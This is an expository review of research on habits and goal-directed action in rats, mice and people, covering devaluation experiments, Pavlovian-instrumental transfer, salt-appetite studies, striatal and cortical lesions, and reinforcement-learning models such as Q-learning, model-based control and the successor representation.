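Perez and Dickinson think that having two levers preserves goal-directed control because rats keep switching between them. Kosaki and Dickinson's rats switched about every ten seconds. A rat gets no grain while it is pressing for sugar, so it keeps experiencing the connection between pressing the other lever and getting grain. If both levers produced the same food, the rat would keep getting that food after it switched, and would no longer experience this connection. As this explanation predicts, Peter Holland found that rats with two responses formed habits when both earned the same food, but not when they earned different foods.

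Other results are less consistent. In one study, rats on an interval schedule with a single response remained sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions. Another found that rats formed habits when the interval was random but not when it was fixed. The rate account can explain why fixed intervals didn't produce habits, because rats slow down after each pellet and speed up as the next one becomes due, so their rate of pressing keeps varying.

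Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports results that the rate account explains less well. His group rewarded rats' presses with food only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the food lost its value. When rats press freely without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit.

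The schedule had left about half the tones without any food. When Bouton's group made every tone bring at least one pellet, the rats formed a habit, even with the number of rewards matched. On the rate account, both groups should have stayed goal-directed, because they pressed and ate mostly during the tone. Bouton suggests that a rat stops paying attention to what it is doing once a signal reliably predicts food, and that this allows the response to become automatic. This does not explain every case, because rats also formed habits with unreliable rewards when the signal was a lever sliding into the chamber. He thinks the lever may be more noticeable than a tone.

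These exceptions rule out the simple idea that each repetition brings an action closer to becoming a habit, as Hull's curve for habit strength might suggest, but they do not show that rats lack habits.

### Failures to produce habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that practice could turn an action into a habit in people too. Volunteers in a brain scanner saw abstract patterns and pressed keys to earn two snacks. Some trained for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

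de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, failed to find such an effect of practice in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a warning appeared on a screen, to avoid a shock to the wrist. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it was safe. If practice had produced a habit, the students who had practised more should have gone on pressing the unnecessary pedal more often. They did not.

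Of the other experiments, one used a loud noise instead of shocks, one required people to stop responding for outcomes that had lost their value, and two were attempts to repeat Tricomi's study. More practice did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of them. The shock experiment is weak evidence against habits because it gave people only 33 trials in one sitting, very few compared with a rat's 500 rewarded presses. The two repeats of Tricomi's study matter more because they used her procedure and had at least 24 people in each group, compared with 15 and 16 in hers.

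Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of extra training on the group averages. When they looked at individuals, though, most people in both groups responded about as much after eating the snack as before. Pool and Gera concluded that one day of the task is enough to produce habits, so two more days add little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these people were still pursuing a goal. Someone who has eaten enough crisps may still want to earn a packet for later, or may press because there is nothing else to do. Such pressing looks like a habit only if the experimenter assumes the person no longer wants the crisps.

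Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of snacks. After one or three days of training, one of the outcomes that had earned money started to cost it. More training again made no difference among the 107 students they analysed, but this time most of the students adjusted to the change in value. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions or to have shown other signs that the devaluation had not worked. When the researchers reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data, they found that habit-like responding there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

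They had predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, but the best statistical description still had two groups. Switching from food to money also changed more than the strength of the devaluation. Even so, their explanation accounts for the pattern within both the earlier data and their own, which makes it more convincing than the idea that habits reach full strength in a day.

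People may still have habits, however. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that people can usually stop a habitual response if they have time to think. In one task, people make old, practised responses when they have to respond very quickly, but the same people respond correctly when they have longer to prepare. If the researchers are right, de Wit's participants may have had habits that the test gave them time to override.

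### Could the rats' habits be a mistake too?

Weak devaluation could also mislead experimenters who work with rats. In the hunger experiments by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, overtrained rats at first seemed insensitive to the pellets' lower value, but they pressed less after they had eaten more of the pellets while not hungry. Some apparent habits may therefore be actions whose outcome the rat has not yet learned to dislike enough.

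This explanation works less well for the comparisons between ratio and interval schedules and between one lever and two. In each comparison, the experimenters devalued the food in the same way for both groups, but only one group adjusted. Weak devaluation alone does not explain why the result depended on how the rats had earned the food.

A more general objection is that experimenters infer a habit when they fail to find an effect of devaluation. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that an animal may ignore devaluation because it is confused, has not learned which action earns which food, or is trying out alternatives now that food has stopped coming. Animal studies are also often small, so they can miss a real difference. Differences between devalued and valued responses are often largest at the start of a test, before extinction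 reduces both, so an experimenter who averages over a long test is more likely to report a habit.

Turner and Balleine tried to find direct evidence of an S-R connection. They trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals, each a combination of light and sound. During one signal only the left lever earned sucrose pellets, and during the other only the right lever did. Both levers earned the same pellets, so a rat could not work out which lever to press from the food it expected. The experimenters then made half the rats ill on three occasions after they had eaten the pellets, and gave the others a harmless injection.

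In extinction, the rats that now disliked the pellets pressed as much as the others. Both groups pressed the correct lever for each signal much more than the wrong one, so the rats with the aversion were not simply confused. When pellets became available again, these rats pressed less than the others and left more of the pellets they earned uneaten, which confirms that the devaluation had worked.

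In a second experiment, one of the signals brought food on only half its presentations during the last three training sessions. Rats with the aversion then pressed less during the unreliable signal, but not during the reliable one. In a single test, the same rats therefore showed a goal-directed action during the unreliable signal and a habit during the reliable one. This result also agrees with Bouton's finding about predictable rewards.

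This is the best evidence so far that rats can have the stimulus-response connections Hull described, although part of it still rests on finding no difference between two groups of ten. Other explanations of that null result are less likely because the rats made a specific response to each signal. They should have stopped pressing if they knew what it produced, and they should not have chosen the correct lever if they had learned nothing about the signals.

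What people call habits in everyday life may be more complicated than single presses. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, propose that habits are sequences of actions that the brain has grouped into a unit and continues to monitor as they are carried out. Watson and colleagues give the example of someone who sets off for the dry cleaner's but drives to work by mistake. The person started the car with a goal, then followed the familiar sequence instead.

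### From habit back to action

Dickinson's account could suggest that once an action becomes a habit, it remains one. In Perez and Dickinson's model, responding becomes steadier as habit strength grows, so the animal gets less of the experience that maintains goal-directed strength. Bouton objects that this treats habit learning as erasing the animal's ability to act for a goal.

Bouton's group found that rats with a well-established habit could return to goal-directed control when the experimenters moved them to a different chamber or gave them unexpected rewards. Rats that had ignored the devaluation of their food in the familiar chamber then took the food's lower value into account, which they could do only if they still knew what the response produced. Bouton compares this with extinction, in which new learning suppresses an old response without erasing it, and the suppression depends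 on the place. Similarly, the habit suppresses the rat's use of what it knows about the outcome, mainly in the place where the habit formed.

Experiments may miss habits that were present throughout training. Watson and colleagues point out that an animal may notice any difference between training and testing, including the effects of the devaluation itself, and start to act for a goal again. A rat that learned to press a lever while hungry, for example, will feel different after eating its fill. Weak devaluation can cause the opposite error, leading experimenters to infer a habit that was not there.

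Christina Gremel and Rui Costa used two settings to produce both goal-directed actions and habits in the same mice. The mice pressed a lever for food on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in the other. When the food's value changed, they adjusted their pressing in the ratio setting but much less in the interval setting, although the movement and the food were the same in both.

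## How cues for reward drive actions: Pavlovian-instrumental transfer

Gremel and Costa's mice had practised pressing the lever in both settings before the test, but a cue can also affect an action that an animal has never performed in its presence. If a tone has signalled food, a rat may press a lever more when it hears the tone, even though the tone never sounded while the rat was learning to press. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. A stimulus-response (S-R) connection between the tone and the press can't explain it, because pressing was never reinforced while the tone was playing.

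### Two sounds, two levers and two foods

The experiment has three stages. First, with no lever in the chamber, a rat hears a tone paired with sucrose and a noise paired with pellets, and the food arrives whatever the rat does. Next, with neither sound playing, the rat learns to press the left lever for sucrose and the right lever for pellets. Finally, the experimenter plays the sounds while the levers are available but deliver no food. Some experimenters reverse the first two stages.

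The table shows the typical pattern, with invented numbers of presses per minute. It also includes clicks that were paired with a third food, which neither lever produced.

| Sound during the test | Left lever (earned sucrose) | Right lever (earned pellets) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Tone (signalled sucrose) | 10 | 5 |
| Noise (signalled pellets) | 5 | 10 |
| Clicks (signalled a third food) | 8 | 8 |

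Campese and Laurent (2023), in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, distinguish two effects. In general transfer, a cue for something good makes the animal work harder at any action that has earned something good, as the clicks do here. In specific transfer, a cue for a particular outcome steers the animal towards the action that earned the same outcome and away from others, as the tone and the noise do.

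An experimenter who uses one cue and one lever can't tell these effects apart. This caused a disagreement about two brain regions, the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. Hall and colleagues (2001), in *Involvement of the central nucleus of the amygdala*, found that transfer disappeared after damage to the amygdala's central nucleus or the accumbens core, but not after damage to the basolateral amygdala or the accumbens shell. Other experimenters found that damage to either the basolateral amygdala or the shell abolished transfer. Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, noticed that Hall's group had used one cue and one lever, while the others had used two levers that earned different foods.

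To test whether this explained the conflict, they first destroyed cells in one of the two parts of the amygdala in some rats and performed a sham operation on others. They then trained the rats with three sounds, three foods and two levers, as in the table above.

| Group | Rats | Specific transfer | General transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham operation | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Basolateral damage | 10 | No | Yes |
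| Central nucleus damage | 10 | Yes | No |

All three groups went to the food tray more often during the sounds in training, so the damage had not stopped them from learning that the sounds meant food. The groups were small. Corbit and Balleine report a probability of less than 0.38 for the difference in general transfer between the sham and central-nucleus groups, which is presumably a misprint, since they call the difference significant.

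The result counts against an older idea that a cue produces a single kind of excitement, which the memory of a particular food then directs towards one lever. If so, damage that removed the general excitement should also have removed the specific effect. Corbit and Balleine propose that the cue reminds the rat of a food, which brings to mind the action that earned it. They suspect that the cue also holds back the other action, because a cue for the other lever's food did not increase pressing.

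The core and shell of the accumbens have similarly distinct roles. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a 2013 review, concludes that rats need the core for general transfer and for adjusting to outcome devaluation, and the shell for specific transfer. In *The influence of nucleus accumbens shell D1 and D2 neurons*, using light to inhibit either type of neuron in the shell weakened specific transfer but left largely intact the animals' ability to choose an action by the value of its outcome.

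### Working for food the rat no longer wants

That last finding agrees with a stranger result from a purely behavioural experiment described by Eder and Dignath. Rats learned to pull a chain and press a lever for different foods, and separately learned which cues went with which food. In a first test, each cue increased the action that had earned the food it signalled. The experimenters then paired one food with illness. In the next extinction test, the rats worked less for that food overall, but its cue still increased the action that had earned it. Corbit and Balleine cite three reports of this kind of result, published between 1990 and 2004.

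Tolman's theory, at least in MacCorquodale and Meehl's version, has difficulty with this. Their equation multiplies the strength of an expectancy by the value of the expected outcome. A cue might strengthen the rat's expectancy that pressing will produce sucrose, but this should increase pressing less once sucrose is worth less. The table uses invented numbers of presses, and devaluation reduces the value of sucrose from 1 to 0.4.

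| | Without the tone | With the tone |
|---|---|---|
| Before devaluation | 10 | 15 |
| After, if the tone's effect depends on the value of sucrose | 4 | 6 |
| After, if it does not | 4 | 9 |

The rats behaved roughly as in the last row. But a simple S-R theory doesn't explain this either, since it gives the rat no reason to choose the sucrose lever when it hears the tone. The rat must have some representation of sucrose that connects the tone to the lever, although the effect of that representation doesn't depend on the current value of sucrose.

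Studies of people have given less consistent results. In one study, people learned to earn two pretend currencies that they could exchange for real money. Once one currency had become worthless, its cue no longer made them work harder for it. But when later experimenters doubled a currency's value, its cue did not become more effective, which would not be expected if people were working out what each action was worth.

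Eder and Dignath argue that specific transfer survives only when devaluation is weak. Their best evidence comes from an experiment with red and yellow lemonade. After the experimenters made one lemonade taste bad, its cue no longer made people work more for it if they had to drink what they earned straight after each block. When people took the lemonade away in bottles instead, the cue's effect disappeared in the first block but returned in the second. Smokers who had just had a cigarette still responded to tobacco cues, but they still chose to work for tobacco more than 40 per cent of the time.

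Weak devaluation probably explains some of the surviving transfer in people. This explanation is less convincing for the rats, because their aversion was strong enough to make them work less for the food when no cue was present. If the cue worked through the food's value, the aversion should have reduced the cue's effect as well.

### How a cue could bring on an action

The usual explanation of specific transfer is a chain from stimulus to outcome to response. The tone activates a representation of sucrose, which activates the action that produced sucrose. The second link reverses the order the rat learned, in which pressing led to sucrose. Thorndike denied that the idea of an act's result tends to produce the act, but Eder and Dignath cite modern experiments in which people are readier to perform an action when they see or hear something related to its effect.

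The chain explains why devaluation can leave transfer intact, because the tone only has to remind the rat of the food, regardless of how much the rat now values it. But the chain doesn't by itself explain why a cue for lemonade loses its effect when the lemonade has been thoroughly spoiled. Something else must be able to stop the action, at least in people.

On a rival account, people use the cue to infer which action is likely to earn a reward. For example, someone who sees the sign for red lemonade concludes that the red-lemonade key is now more likely to work. In one experiment, researchers told people that each cue showed which action would not earn a reward, and the usual preference reversed. A chain of associations cannot easily explain this. In a follow-up, however, a demanding mental task eliminated the reversed effect but did not change the ordinary one. People therefore seem able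 to reason about the cues, but the ordinary effect may not require much reasoning.

For the rats, this account has the same problem as MacCorquodale and Meehl's equation. A signal that the lever is now more likely to produce a disgusting food gives a rat no reason to press it. The stimulus-outcome-response chain therefore explains the rats' behavior better, though people probably use both processes.

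### From r_G to two-process theory

Hull had proposed a similar chain in the 1930s, with r_G, the fragment of eating that occurs before the food arrives, as the middle link. On this account of transfer, lever training would connect the feeling of starting to eat sucrose to the left press. The tone would separately come to evoke the same eating movements, so when it sounded in the test, the rat would feel them and press left. This explanation works best when each lever is trained in its own session, as it was in Corbit and Balleine's experiment.

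General transfer fits Spence's view that r_G produces incentive motivation, K, because a cue that evokes a vigorous r_G should increase instrumental responding in general.

In 1967 Rescorla and Solomon kept much of this scheme but replaced the movements with a state of the brain. In their two-process theory, reinforcement teaches the animal what to do, while Pavlovian conditioning lets a cue evoke this state, which raises or lowers the animal's motivation to do it. Experimenters can test this by conditioning a cue on its own and then presenting it while the animal performs the learned action. William Estes had published an early experiment of this kind in 1943.

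A state that is simply good or bad can explain general transfer, but not why a tone makes an animal press one lever more than another. Milton Trapold found that rats learned faster when each correct response earned a different food. He and Bruce Overmier therefore argued in 1972 that the state is an expectation of a particular outcome, and that this expectation can serve as a stimulus for action.

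Hull was right that anticipating a food can trigger an action without the animal weighing what the food is worth. His and Spence's system could also explain both kinds of transfer, with K producing the general kind and the sensations from r_G producing the specific kind. But they were probably wrong to derive both from the same bit of chewing or licking. One reason is that brain damage can remove either effect and spare the other. Another is that a food that now disgusts the rat should evoke a weaker fragment of eating, so on their account its cue should have less effect on lever pressing.

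### Brine for a rat that needs salt

A cue for food can continue to influence a rat's actions after the food has been devalued and the rat no longer wants it. In experiments on salt appetite, a cue for salt can become attractive to a rat that has never enjoyed salt.

Dolan and Dayan describe the older form of these experiments, in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either plain water or a sodium solution. When the experimenters later made the rats short of salt, those that had earned sodium pressed more, even in extinction. This looks like latent learning about what the lever produced.

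Anthony Dickinson and a colleague showed in 1983 that when rats short of salt press more, this need not depend on their knowing that pressing produces salt water. In a simplified description by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, all the rats received both salt water and plain water. For some, pressing opened the door to the salt water, and the door to the plain water opened by itself. For others it was the reverse. Once short of salt, both groups pressed equally often, so their knowledge of what pressing produced made no difference. Rats that had tasted more salt water during training pressed more. The chamber itself had apparently become a cue for salt and made them more active, as in general transfer.

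Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested the cue more directly. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a squirt of water about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. The rats did not have to press a lever. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

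After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that made them need salt, a state they had never experienced. The next day the rats were shown the levers without any liquid. They went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not reliably change. When their sodium had returned to normal several days later, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

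The rats approached the cue itself and had no separately trained action to perform, so this was not a transfer experiment. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped another lever become attractive. Still, the change was specific to the salt lever and came before the rats had tasted the brine in their new state.

More than 80 per cent of the rats also licked their lips or paws as they waited by the salt lever. Hull would have recognised this as a part of eating that occurs before the food arrives. But his r_G is a fragment of what the animal did at the goal in the past, and these rats had gaped and shaken their heads at the brine, so by his account the lever should have evoked part of that disgust reaction.

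### What kind of learning would allow this?

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that a stored value cannot explain the rats' behaviour. If the rats had stored only how good or bad the salt lever had been, that value would still have been negative on the day of the test. They must have remembered that the lever predicted saltiness, and some process must have evaluated saltiness afresh. Remembering past outcomes would not have been enough either, because the brine had tasted nasty every time.

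Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which can be written as

attraction of the cue = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the value learned from the outcome, κ (kappa) depends on the present state of the body and brain, and γV is the discounted value of what comes later. Suppose r is −2 and nothing comes later. In the training state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue has a value of −2 and repels the rat. If salt need raises κ to about 55, the logarithm is 4, and the cue's value becomes +2 and attracts the rat. The equation describes this reversal but doesn't explain why κ rises for the salt lever in particular. Explaining that requires a link between the lever, the taste of salt and the need for salt.

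Byrnes has tried to explain what supplies the link. In an early post that he now marks as deprecated, he argued that no algorithm could do what the rats did if it learned what is rewarding only from past rewards. This rules out every method that stores values without a model of the world, and some methods that plan, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. An algorithm could do it if it could use the true reward function to evaluate situations it had only imagined, but Byrnes doubted that brains work this way.

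In his later account, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) compares the rats with the salt lever to rats that had learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water. When the sugar-water rats became thirsty, they did not favour that lever unless they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. Byrnes asks why they needed this experience when the rats with the salt lever did not.

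Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that are largely innate, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning parts make a general prediction of how well things are going and many narrow predictions, such as that salt is about to arrive. The general prediction can take thirst into account only after the rat has experienced sugar water while thirsty. The narrow predictions go to innate circuits. One of these circuits in effect treats expecting salt as good when the body lacks it. The salt lever evoked the same prediction as before, but the circuit now responded to it differently.

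He suggests that narrow predictions fade quickly when a delay or another step comes before the outcome. The salt lever came immediately before the brine, whereas a rat that presses for sugar water still has to walk to it and open a flap. In an experiment he cites, rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when full but seldom went on to the food behind the flap. This agrees with Balleine and colleagues' finding that illness can affect the action nearest the food before the rat tastes the food again. The kind of need is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Robinson and Berridge note that newly salt-deprived rats have also failed to choose actions that earned salt until they tasted it again.

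If Byrnes is right, an algorithm that learns only a single score for each situation could not do something the rats can. It would need separate predictions of particular outcomes and a rule, not learned from reward, for how good each one is in the animal's present state. But he also mentions an explanation that wouldn't require these additions. Laboratory rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt, and because their ordinary food is slightly salty, they could have learned that salty things are good in that state and generalised from the food to the brine. He doesn't favour this explanation but thinks it is worth testing.

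## Two forms of control in brain circuits and in computation

Normal rats press a lever either for its outcome or out of habit, depending on their training. If the two kinds of control depend on different parts of the brain, damage to one part should leave a rat with only the other kind of control.

### Lesions that remove one kind of control

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the outer part of the dorsal striatum in some rats and performed sham operations on others. All the rats pressed a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which normally produce habits. Sucrose was then paired with illness for some rats in each group, and these rats came to avoid it about equally with or without the damage. In extinction, the aversion reduced lever pressing in the rats with dorsolateral damage but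 not in the sham-operated rats.

Damage to the inner part has the opposite effect. *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning* describes rats that learned to press two levers for different outcomes. Unlike normal rats, those with damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum did not adjust to one outcome losing its value or to changes in whether they needed to press to get it.

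Two neighbouring areas of frontal cortex differ in a similar way. In the most direct comparison, each rat earned about 50 rewards on one lever and about 500 on another in a different chamber, then ate its fill of one of the foods. The table gives Dolan and Dayan's summary of the results.

| Damage | Lever with little training | Lever with long training |
|---|---|---|
| None (sham operation) | Sensitive to devaluation | Insensitive |
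| Prelimbic cortex | Insensitive | Insensitive |
| Infralimbic cortex | Sensitive | Sensitive |

Drummond and Niv (2024) compare the results of lesion studies with the predictions of Tolman and Thorndike. Rats with prelimbic lesions behave as Thorndike would have expected, and rats with dorsolateral lesions behave as Tolman would have.

The dorsolateral and infralimbic results are the stronger part of this evidence. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that a rat with brain damage may be insensitive to devaluation because it is confused, not because it is acting out of habit. But confusion cannot easily explain why damage makes a rat respond correctly to a change in the food. These rats must have had knowledge that their habits normally kept them from using, as did Packard and McGaugh's rats, which went back to the old place when lidocaine silenced the dorsal striatum.

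The two forms of control are easier to separate in behaviour than in anatomy. Damage to the prelimbic cortex prevents goal-directed control only if it occurs before training, so this area seems to help rats learn what an action produces but not to store that knowledge. Dolan and Dayan also note that there is no known direct connection from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum, although both support habits.

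### Stored values and calculated values

Lesions can show that two kinds of control are separable, but not what each one computes. To describe the computations, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, borrowed two kinds of algorithm from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how programs can learn from reward which actions to take. A model-free algorithm stores, or caches, a single estimate for each action in each situation of how much reward will eventually follow. A model-based algorithm stores what each action leads to in each situation and how good each result is, then uses this information to calculate the value of an action when it has to choose.

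Suppose a rat presses a lever, which drops a pellet into a tray, and then goes to the tray and eats. In Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, each step produces a prediction error:

δ = r + γ × (cached value of the best next action) − Q

Here Q is the cached value of the action just taken and r is any reward it brought. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm then changes the cached value by a fraction η of the error:

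new Q = Q + η × δ

In this example the pellet is worth 1, η is 0.5, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Trial | Error on pressing | Q for pressing afterwards | Error on going to the tray | Q for going to the tray afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

Pressing never brings reward directly, but from the second trial on it gains value because it leads to a situation where another action now has value. Learning therefore spreads backwards from the food, much as Hull said it does in a maze. With more trials, both values approach 1. Many neuroscientists think bursts of the chemical messenger dopamine carry this prediction error to the striatum.

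A model-based algorithm instead calculates

Q = sum over possible results of [probability of the result × (reward there + γ × value of the best next action)]

For a single step, this is the multiplication MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed in the 1950s, with a probability in place of the strength of an expectancy. In the example, pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, going to the tray leads to eating the pellet, and the pellet is worth 1, so pressing is worth 1.

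The experimenter now makes the pellets worthless to the rat in another cage.

| | Cached value of pressing | Calculated value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| After long training | 1 | 1 |
| After devaluation, before the test | 1 | 0 |

The cached value stays at 1 because the rat has not pressed the lever since the pellet was devalued, and the value does not include what the reward was. During the extinction test, the cached value falls as presses go unrewarded, but it falls just as fast in rats whose food is still good. The calculated value drops to 0 as soon as the rat knows the pellet is now worthless, which it may have to learn by tasting it.

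If the lever still delivered the spoiled pellets, the cached value would adjust slowly. After the first worthless pellet, the value of going to the tray would fall to 0.5, but the value of pressing would stay at 1 until the next press lowered it to 0.75.

### Choosing between two estimates

A brain with both algorithms needs a way to decide which one to use. Daw and colleagues proposed that each algorithm tracks the uncertainty of its value estimate, as the variance of a probability distribution over the true value, and that the less uncertain estimate controls the choice.

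The model-based estimate is usually more certain at first, because one new fact about part of the task immediately changes the calculated value of every action that leads there. Cached values use experience less efficiently, since new information about the food passes back one step at a time. But a long search through possible futures has to take shortcuts, and Daw and colleagues assumed that each extra step adds some error. They also assumed that the task can change, so old experience gradually becomes less relevant and neither estimate ever becomes perfectly certain. The variances below are invented.

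| Action and training | Cached | Calculated | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing, early in training | 0.040 | 0.030 | Calculated |
| Pressing, after long training | 0.010 | 0.012 | Cached |
| Going to the tray, after long training | 0.010 | 0.008 | Calculated |
| Pressing, after long training with two actions and two foods | 0.018 | 0.015 | Calculated |

With long practice, pressing the lever becomes a habit, because calculating its value takes two steps and the cached value is no longer much less accurate. Calculating the value of going to the food tray takes only one step, so that action can stay goal-directed. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which reduces the accuracy of cached values more than that of calculated ones.

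The simulations reproduced all four patterns, but the evidence for the third is weak. In the experiment Daw and colleagues used, devaluation significantly affected visits to the tray after extensive training only when the control rats were combined with two groups that had brain damage. Their simulated rat makes a few separate choices on each trial and has no rate of pressing, so the model does not directly explain why ratio and interval schedules have such different effects.

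Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a different rule, in which the animal calculates only when it can expect to gain more reward from the answer than it loses by the delay. Suppose the cached values of two levers are 0.6 and 0.5, but the first lever's true value could equally well be 0.3 or 0.9. If it is 0.3, finding out lets the rat switch and gain 0.2. If it is 0.9, the rat gains nothing by finding out, because it would have chosen that lever anyway. The average gain is therefore 0.1. If the calculation takes half a second and the rat has been earning 0.1 per second, it loses only 0.05 by the delay, so it should calculate. After long practice, the first lever's value might range only from 0.55 to 0.65. The rat should then act at once, because no answer would change its choice.

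This rule explains why choices get faster with practice. It also fits an old observation that rats pause at a maze junction and look from one arm to the other, but do so less once they know the maze well. When two levers have equal values, a small error could always change the choice, so the rat should keep calculating however long it trains. A well-trained rat with one obviously best action has no reason to check it, even after devaluation, because devaluation does not alter the cached estimates. Keramati and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the calculation gives a perfectly accurate answer, which is doubtful when the task has just changed.

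### A cached value is not Hull's connection

This work captures Tolman's theory fairly well in mathematical form, but its cached values differ from Hull's habits in an important way. Hull's habit strength never falls, whereas a cached value is a prediction of how much reward will come, and it falls when less comes than predicted. A rat that acts on cached values therefore expects reward, but not a particular outcome.

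Such a rat would slow down after its reward was cut, as Crespi's rats did. But it could not use two equally good foods to tell two correct responses apart, which Trapold's rats seem to have done. Cached values therefore lie somewhere between the two old theories, since they store how good an action is but not which outcome follows it.

Some model-free algorithms are closer to Thorndike's theory. They store a policy, which is a set of tendencies to take each action in each situation, and use prediction errors to strengthen or weaken those tendencies, as policy-gradient training does in AI systems. The reward changes the tendencies without becoming part of them. In an actor-critic algorithm, a separate component called the critic predicts reward and supplies the errors.

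### The successor representation

An animal could also pass a devaluation test without calculating step by step. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review an algorithm that stores how often each situation is likely to follow the present one, with later visits counting for less. This is the successor representation. The value of a situation is then

sum over future situations of (expected visits × reward there)

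Suppose a rat has learned that a left turn leads through a white box to sucrose, worth 1, and a right turn leads through a black box to grain, worth 0.6. For the left turn, the rat stores one expected visit to the white box and one to the sucrose, but not the fact that the box leads to the sucrose. With the rat away from the junction, the experimenter then either makes the sucrose worthless or swaps the foods and starts the rat inside each box so that it discovers the swap.

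| Change | Cached values | Successor representation | Model-based calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Left | Left |
| Sucrose becomes worthless | Left | Right | Right |
| The white box now leads to grain and the black box to sucrose | Left | Left | Right |

The successor representation handles the second row because it keeps predicted visits separate from rewards. When the sucrose becomes worthless, the rat needs to change only one number, the reward value of sucrose. In the last row, the rat has learned something new about the boxes, but its prediction for the left turn still includes sucrose. It has to make the turn again, or rehearse it in some way, to update that prediction. The predicted visits also depend on the animal's past behavior, so they can mislead it when it should make a different choice later in the route.

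A rat with this representation would show latent learning, because it could learn which places follow which without any reward. It would also avoid a goal box where it had been shocked. But it would have trouble when a familiar path was blocked, which is how Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested what rats expect. Most evidence that rats are goal-directed comes from changing the value of outcomes, so it shows that rats represent outcomes but not that they work through the steps towards them.

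### Repetition as a teacher

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig made the opposite change to the standard picture and took value out of habits altogether. In *Habits without values*, a habit grows through the direct strengthening of recent actions, whatever those actions earned. A simple version of the rule is

new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength)

for the action the animal has just taken in that situation, while the strengths of the alternatives decline. The term in brackets is an action prediction error, which is large when the action was unexpected in that situation and small when it was routine. With α at 0.1, the strength after ten repetitions is 0.65, the same as in the earlier example of Hull's curve. But Hull counted only reinforced trials, whereas this rule counts every repetition, which brings it closer to Guthrie's theory and to Thorndike's law of exercise.

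Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a signal of this kind in mice in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025). A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went to a port on the left or right for a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at the rear, and in the ventral striatum, which is lower and further forward.

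Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to reward. This rise shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning did not account for the decline. The rise was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the movement was the same. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change dopamine in the tail.

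The researchers tested whether this dopamine contributes to learning by using light to trigger its release as mice made the choice associated with one of the sounds. Over the session, the mice chose that side increasingly often. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice did not seek out a place where they received the stimulation, so the stimulation does not seem to have acted as a reward.

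A learner that only repeats its past actions cannot discover which ones are rewarded. When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated one, it kept choosing left and right at random, because that was what it had done before. When they combined it with a learner that used reward prediction errors, it sped up learning and gradually took over control of the choices. Consistent with this, silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect on mice early in training, but it increasingly disrupted their choices once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

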